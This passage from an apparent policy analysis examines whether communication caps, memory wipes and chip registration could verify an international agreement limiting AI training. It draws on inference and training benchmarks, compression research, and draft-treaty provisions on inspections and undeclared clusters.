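Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s cap was based on an estimate of 85 KB/s for H100s serving Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. For 72 current chips serving DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s, or 11.5 Mb/s, which is more than eleven times that cap. Their estimate also exceeds the hard cap of 1 MB/s in their own paper and the range of 1 to 10 Mb/s that they suggest as a starting point for negotiations. The prototype did not reveal this conflict because its servers handled so few requests.

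Benchmark results suggest that the estimate was about right for 2026 and will soon be too low. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how fast systems run standard models. NVIDIA's results from September 2025 give 5,842 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300, its fastest product at the time. A year later, NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 2.7 million tokens per second for four GB300 racks, or about 9,400 per chip, and 1.18 million for a single rack of the new Vera Rubin generation. At two bytes per token, this gives:

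| Rack of 72 chips | Tokens per second | As plain tokens | Compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, September 2025 | 421,000 | 0.84 MB/s (6.7 Mb/s) | 0.7 Mb/s |
| GB300, September 2026 | 676,000 | 1.35 MB/s (10.8 Mb/s) | 1.1 Mb/s |
| Vera Rubin, September 2026 | 1,183,000 | 2.37 MB/s (18.9 Mb/s) | 1.9 Mb/s |

The amount of text a top-end rack could produce grew 2.8-fold in one year. More than half of that growth came from a new chip, but the GB300 itself became 60% faster. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software improvements raised performance by up to 1.6-fold between the two latest rounds. So the parties cannot set a cap by inspecting the hardware once, because the same chips may need more bandwidth a few months later.

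These are peak rates, and a real service produces fewer tokens in quieter hours or when it must respond faster. When each user must receive a new token every 15 milliseconds, the Vera Rubin rack produces 653,000 tokens per second, or 1.3 MB/s. Smaller models need more bandwidth because they generate tokens faster. A GB300 rack generates about 1.2 million tokens per second with gpt-oss, an open model with 120 billion weights, and needs almost twice the bandwidth it does with DeepSeek-R1. A cap that suits the largest models would therefore restrict smaller models the most, although they are usually of less concern.

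With a limit of 1 Mb/s, a rack could send out 62,500 plain tokens per second. The Vera Rubin rack would have to run at about 5% of its full speed, which no commercial operator would accept. With a limit of 1 MB/s, it could run at about 42%.

Even two bytes per token is optimistic for existing software. The usual format takes about 250 bytes per token by Cankaya's figure, so the same rack would send almost 300 MB/s. The prover would have to strip the text to bare tokens before it passes through the capped link and restore the format on the other side.

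### Compressing the text

The prover can compress text much further than by sending bare tokens. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far text from language models can be compressed. To compress text without changing it, the paper used arithmetic coding, with a small language model predicting each next token. A token that the model assigned a high probability takes a fraction of a bit, while an unlikely one takes many bits. The receiver runs the same model and uses its predictions to recover the exact text.

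An unmodified 7-billion-weight model compressed chat text to 18% of the size of the plain tokens, compared with 77% for gzip, a standard compression program. Rinberg and colleagues then trained small add-ons to the model for ten topics, such as code and business writing. Using the add-on that matched the text's topic reduced the average to 9%. A program that chose the add-on from the user's prompt achieved 10%. It identified the topic correctly only 55% of the time, but most of the wrong add-ons also improved compression.

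At 10%, a GB300 rack would need 1.1 Mb/s and a Vera Rubin rack 1.9 Mb/s. Compression therefore makes a cap close to the original barely possible again. Scher and Thiergart expected tokens to compress to less than one bit each, but the measured average is about 1.5 bits. Even at one bit, the Vera Rubin rack would slightly exceed 1 Mb/s.

To achieve this saving, the small model has to process every token at both ends of the link. Judging by the number of weights involved, this takes roughly a fifth as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1 needs to generate the token. The two ends must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. If they round differently at a single point, the receiver can misread one token and then lose the rest of the message. Rounding differences also complicate recomputation, so a prover that solves the problem for one purpose would also have made progress on the other.

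Rinberg and colleagues also tried methods that change the text. When they asked the model to restate its solutions to competition problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result was 3 to 4% of the original size. In a more extreme scheme, a small model outside the link drafts an answer and the large model inside replies to ten yes-or-no questions about it. On easier tests, the small model then corrected 23% to 72% of the answers that it had got wrong and the large model had got right, though much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. Paying customers probably wouldn't accept either method as a general replacement for the large model's own words, but a government that wanted to keep a very capable model under tight control might.

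Compression would also help prohibited training. Rollouts in reinforcement learning are text too, so ten times as many would fit through the same link.

### Pictures and cached context

Pods that handle images need far more bandwidth than pods that handle only compressed text. In one MLPerf test, a Vera Rubin rack classified 2,393 products per second from pictures and descriptions. If each picture is 100 KB, the rack has to receive about 240 MB/s, or 1.9 Gb/s, which is almost twice Lucid Computing's loose cap.

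Separate limits for each direction would solve this problem. The pod could receive pictures at full speed and still send out very little, because its answers are short. Training would remain slow, because every pod in a distributed run has to send updates as well as receive them. Separate limits would also help when a model reads long documents and writes brief summaries. However, a loose inbound limit would make it easier to deliver new weights for reinforcement learning. Separate limits also do not help pods that generate images, because they send out large files. Those pods would need a different rule, such as the additional oversight that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

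The way developers now run large models poses a harder problem. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, they generate the answer token by token, which mostly requires fast memory. During prefill, the model stores intermediate results for each token of the prompt in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. Many operators run the two phases on different machines and send the cache from one to the other. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers do this in production.

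*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured the cache for an internal model with a trillion weights. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, the cache is 735 MB, about 11,000 times the size of the text, which is about 65 KB. Eight H200 chips produce this cache in 1.84 seconds, but sending it would take 98 minutes at 1 Mb/s, 12 minutes at 1 MB/s and 6 seconds at 1 Gb/s.

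That model was designed to keep its cache small, so most of its layers store a fixed-size summary instead of separate results for every token. Some models of the older type produce far more cache. For example, eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5, which has 229 billion weights, generate almost 60 Gb/s of cache for prompts of the same length.

The researchers wanted to show that the two phases could run in separate data centres. They calculated that a group of 32 H200s handling only long prompts would send an average of 13 Gb/s to the chips that write the answers. An ordinary data-centre link can easily carry that much, but 13 Gb/s is about 27 times the 480 Mb/s that a pod of 128 H100s would send if it trained Llama 3.1 405B with Covenant-72B's methods. Inference therefore needs much less communication than training only if each request is handled entirely inside one pod, and the verifier would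 have to require that.

Requiring operators to keep both phases in one pod seems affordable. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports that splitting the work between two kinds of chip in separate clusters yields about 15% more output for the same money than using a single cluster. Operators would give up roughly that much under the requirement, at least with long prompts like those in the calculation. A pod of 72 chips is large enough to assign some chips to each phase.

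Losing the ability to reuse old caches is a bigger problem. When an AI agent works on a task, each request usually repeats everything that came before and adds a little new text. Operators save the cache from the previous request and process only the new part. If caches can't leave a pod, the next request has to return to the same pod, or a new pod has to process the whole history again. Lucid Computing's design sends each request to a random pod to make pipelines harder, so pods would have to repeat most of this work. The prototype left caching out, so it did not test this.

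### Where the limit could go

A cap of 2 Mb/s would be just enough for inference on a Vera Rubin rack in pods that handle only text, finish every request themselves and compress their output to a tenth of its size. The cap would slow a Llama-sized training run about 240-fold with Covenant-72B's methods, about 50-fold with Scher and Thiergart's allowance, and about 7-fold with the unproven combination. By Rahman's two-year standard, the limit would be useful in the first two cases and borderline in the third.

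Without compression, the cap would have to be around 20 Mb/s. Of the same three slowdowns, the first two would then be about 24-fold and 5-fold, and the third would disappear. The cap would also let reinforcement learning continue at close to its normal pace. An update with the changed weights of DeepSeek-R1 (about 10 GB) would arrive in a little over an hour, while one training step of Kimi K2 took almost four hours. Whether the prover compresses its text therefore matters more than any other detail of the arrangement, and the agreement would have to require compression.

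No single limit works for every pod. A pod that generates images or exchanges caches needs hundreds or thousands of times as much bandwidth as one that writes text, and a cap at that level would no longer slow training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also conclude that limits should depend on the kind of inference, the number of requests and the size of what the pod sends. The strict cap could still cover most of a data centre if the prover kept the exceptions in a few pods under closer supervision. However, the more the limit depends on a pod's intended work, the more the verifier has to know about that work, which weakens the main attraction of a cap, that the verifier doesn't need this knowledge.

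### What one pod can train by itself

Even a perfect cap leaves the links inside the pod alone. The amount of training this permits depends on the pod's speed and on how long it runs. Rahman lists 162 petaFLOP per second (1.62 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) for a rack of 72 GB200 chips using 16-bit arithmetic. If training uses 40% of this, a month of 30 days gives

1.62 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

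or about 2 × 10²⁴ in a year. At 20 training tokens per weight, a year would be enough for a model with about 130 billion weights. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for most of its calculations, could at best double these figures.

| Pod | FLOP per month at 40% | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GB200s | 1.7 × 10²³ | 6 months | 5 years |
| 384 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2.4 × 10²³ | 4 months | 3.5 years |
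| 256 H100s | 2.6 × 10²³ | 4 months | 3 years |
| 8,960 Google TPU v5ps | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The last row shows that a verifier can't just use the manufacturer's definition of a pod. The prover would have to divide a Google pod into smaller groups for a cap to have any effect.

For the other pods, the answer depends on the threshold. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a GB200 rack about 50 years. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵ FLOP, which a single rack still could not reach within the two years that Rahman considers realistic. But a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP, which one rack could exceed in half a year, so no cap on outside traffic could enforce that threshold with pods of this size.

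To stay below 10²⁴ FLOP over two years, a pod could have no more than about 18 GB200s, or nine if the trainer got the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic. Pods that small would serve the largest models badly. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, which tests a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights, reports that links between servers are 18 times slower than those inside a rack, so spreading a model's experts over many chips only works well within the rack. For Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis found that spreading the experts over more chips raised peak output from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per chip. A prover with small pods might therefore need up to three times as many chips to serve the same customers.

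## Whether a limit can be enforced on real hardware

All these calculations assume that a pod sends no more than the agreed amount. The verifier has to confirm this on equipment that the prover owns, houses and repairs. The prover can impose a cap with software, network cards, slower cables or features of the chips. These options differ mainly in what the verifier has to trust.

### Software on the prover's servers

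Software is the quickest option. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy monitors and limiters like theirs in a couple of person-weeks, without buying hardware or changing the code that runs the models. The verifier supplies the program and the prover installs it. The prover must then vouch that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its figures. It can simply say so, or have a security chip sign the figures.

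Sarbakysh and Moskvin built the version without such a chip and call it "trivially spoofable", because the prover controls both the measurement and the report. They see it as a way to build confidence within a single country. It would prove very little between rival states, but it could help them prepare to agree on a cap, because they first need to know how much traffic normal inference produces.

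### Network cards that limit each tray

In 2026, Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray (a removable server in a rack). It uses a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. A DPU can hold back traffic above the limit regardless of which program the tray is running. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see the prototype's success as further evidence that bandwidth limits are practical.

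With a DPU, the verifier no longer has to trust the tray's own software, but it does have to trust the DPU, so it needs to know who made the card, what firmware it runs and who can change its settings. The verifier also has to account for every other path by which data could leave the tray. In large training clusters, each AI chip usually has its own network card, and the prover would have to remove or limit those cards too.

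Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install a limiting device that it made itself, with the two connected in series. Traffic then passes at the lower of the two limits, so a cheater would have to subvert both devices. This works better for caps than for counters, because two counters that disagree leave the parties with a dispute. However, either side's device can interrupt the service, by accident or on purpose.

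### Slow cables and inspectors

Scher and Thiergart's switchable equipment, which they expected to take less than two years, is one of the simpler methods, which limit the wiring itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such limits in a draft treaty for the United States, China and other states. The draft would let an international technical body restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips, for example by requiring slow cables.

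At first, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the technical body could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which would give owners a reason to make inspection easy.

Scher and colleagues point to nuclear precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Data-centre inspectors have a somewhat different job, because they must establish that a link does not exist. Lucid Computing would have them look inside the servers at least once for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. After that, its design relies on cameras, purpose-built enclosures, random spot checks and countermeasures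 against wireless connections. The cap depends on physical security, but the company leaves a full analysis of that security for later.

Repairs make a communication limit harder to enforce, because replacing a part means opening a secured enclosure, which inspectors must then check again. Meta's Llama cluster had about eight unexpected interruptions a day.

The operator would also have to change its software. In Lucid Computing's design, a pod may only receive prompts and return answers. It cannot search the web or run code itself, so it sends a short request to a program outside the pod, which does the work and returns the result as a new prompt. Lucid Computing considers this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It expects ordinary text services to need only modest changes, but it expects much more disruption to fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research code.

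### Limits inside the chips

Cankaya and colleagues list several proposed controls on or around the chip, including protected areas of a processor that can prove which code is running, small extra chips that monitor traffic to memory, and tamper-proof enclosures. If a chip enforced its own cap, the cap would apply wherever the chip was, so inspectors would not have to guard the cables.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that good mechanisms for such chips would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes an adversary with a state's skills that would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Supplying new chips that have these features could take four years, but Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing chips in one to two years if authorities already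 knew where the chips were.

The owner would have such chips for years and could study them for flaws. The draft treaty also allows mechanisms that disable chips remotely when the parties cannot verify compliance. A government may be reluctant to depend on chips that a rival could help switch off.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Readiness | Main cost | How to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
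| Software | the prover's servers | weeks | staff time | remove the program | the prover controls the figures |
| Network card on each tray | the card and its firmware | prototype in 2026 | one card per tray | change a setting | other ways out of the tray |
| Slow cables | its own inspectors | under two years | lasting inspections | replace the cables | hidden links, frequent repairs |
| Limits in chips | the chip's design and maker | two to five years, then production | new or modified chips | depends on who controls the keys | attacks by the chip's owner |

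For rival states that want an agreement soon, slow cables seem the best choice, perhaps with a limiter from each side as a second barrier. Inspectors can see that a cable is missing, while the other methods require them to trust electronics they cannot easily examine.

### Wiping a pod's memory

A pod consisting of one rack of 72 GB200s can do about 10²⁴ FLOP of training by itself in six months. Memory wipes would help limit this. The prover would periodically erase everything the pod stores and reload only approved software and weights, so any training progress that had not left the pod would be lost.

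The verifier needs proof that the memory is empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The prover fills the memory with data that the verifier can predict, and the verifier asks for the values at random locations. If the right answers arrive quickly enough, the memory must contain that data, which leaves no room for anything else.

Sending enough data to fill a whole rack, about 500 TB, would take two to three hours at 400 Gb/s. Amodo Design instead has the machine generate the data from a short starting value. Each location n receives a label

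L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

where H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the locations on which n depends, and ‖ means that the values are joined together. A cheater who had not stored a label would have to recompute many others first. The processor in the tests calculated 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for an answer. For ordinary memory, Amodo Design therefore used only labels that take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

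Most of the computing produces intermediate labels that the machine later discards. If 130 GiB of memory were treated as one block, the machine would have to compute about 2,000 labels for each one it kept, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks and filling them in parallel is much faster. Amodo Design measured this on a server with H200 chips and scaled up the result to estimate that a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes.

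That estimate leaves out the disks. A 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s averaged only 160 MiB/s, because it slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB. At that rate, a GB200 tray with 15 TB of disks would take more than 24 hours to wipe. Writing to several drives at once might help, as might keeping the disks outside the trays. The prover also has to wipe all connected memory at the same time, or data could be moved from one place to another and survive. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it. The operating system and drivers would also occupy a small area of the machine's memory that the prover could not erase. Amodo Design hopes to keep this area under 1 GiB.

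A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of the pod's time. Between wipes, a GB200 rack could perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of 10²⁴. To continue a run the next day, the prover would have to send the training state out at the capped rate and later bring it back. For Llama 3.1 405B, that state is about 5.7 TB, which would take 17 months to send at 1 Mb/s. A small model's training state could still be sent in a day, so wiping, like the cap itself, mainly restricts the training of large models.

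If a wipe takes 24 hours, even weekly wipes take up one day in seven. Joshua Clymer's suggestion of a wipe every few minutes is far from feasible with either figure. Wipes are therefore probably usable only if the disks are removed. Cankaya adds wipes as an extra layer to the system of network taps and recomputation, so that system does not depend on wipes alone.

### Which chips an owner must declare

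No cap works in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Hidden chips also weaken the caps elsewhere, because they could compute reinforcement-learning updates from rollouts that capped pods generate. An agreement needs a rule about which chips owners must declare and a way to find undeclared ones.

Hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale AI development needs conspicuous facilities, that governments can restrict access to physical chips, and that inspectors can measure the chips' capabilities, partly from how they are connected.

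The United States briefly had a reporting rule based partly on link speed. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster whose machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 Gb/s, and could together theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That computing capacity corresponds to about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 using 8-bit arithmetic. In September 2024, BIS proposed raising the link speed to 300 Gb/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had adopted the proposal.

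Under this definition, a cluster with slow links did not count, however many chips it had. That was reasonable as long as large runs needed fast links everywhere. With low-communication training, a threshold based on link speed could miss clusters that can train large models.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold about 6,000 times lower. It covers any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, such as a single GB200 rack or three servers with eight H100s each. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gb/s, or if the owner has networked them to work together. A data centre above the threshold must therefore be registered even if its cables are slow. Slow cables only help to show afterwards that nobody is using it for large training runs.

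Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because very few individuals own that many. In 2025 they cost about $500,000. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, the chips would perform 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft requires inspectors' approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴.

The memory threshold of 1,280 GB is meant to prevent training spread over many unregistered sites, each of which would usually have to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough memory for 80 billion weights. If the treaty had been in force, every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because each used eight B200s, which together exceed both the speed and memory thresholds.

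A state could still find ways to work below these thresholds. At 8 bytes per weight, the same memory holds a model twice as large, and in Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP across unregistered sites cost only $12.9 million, with connections of 1 Gb/s. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. To keep pace, the threshold would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years.

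For this reason, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and into distributed training outside monitored facilities. Verifying compliance requires interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside some organisations. A cap that needs this protection loses much of the simplicity and privacy that make it attractive.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

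The draft gives states 120 days to register all covered clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

A register is easier to keep complete for new chips than for existing ones. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. But China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. At the chip speed they assume, 100,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP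 in a year, around 80 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

How easily a verifier could find hidden chips depends on how many are in one place. The table gives Scher and colleagues' schedule and the methods they rate as very useful for checking another state, other than that state's own declarations.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Very useful methods |
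|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 | satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | the same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | sales records, inspections, black market, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | sales records, inspections, black market, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | sales records, black market, whistleblowers |

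The ratings are their own judgement. The schedule is ambitious and, for the smallest clusters, conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline. The general pattern is plausible, though. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, which requires special power lines and cooling, whereas 16 H100s use about as much electricity as 16 American homes.

For clusters of up to 1,000 chips, the verifier depends mainly on records and people inside the other state. That works well against companies and private owners, who have to fear their own government. If the government is hiding the chips, it can also undermine the search. Scher and colleagues concede that registration may not give enough assurance in that case. Tracking software on the chips would not help much either, since an owner can decline to install it.

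Challenge inspections are meant for such cases. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the treaty's Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its founding members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other side would still not know whether the site contained any chips. Negotiators could correct this by letting one member order an inspection alone.

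Whistleblowers are harder for a government to control. The draft promises them protection from retaliation, asylum for themselves and their families, and safe passage abroad. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalised secret project involves many people, any of whom might talk. Their argument is convincing for a data centre with 10,000 chips, which needs builders, suppliers and technicians, but a few trusted people could run a cluster of 100. Someone in a closed state may also have no safe way to reach a foreign inspector.

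In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any such system can work without trust. The parties still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and each has to believe that the other will not use inspections for spying. Friedman is criticizing Plan A, a proposed agreement that aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Even with that coverage, a world with 4 million H100s would have 40,000 chips outside the agreement, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.
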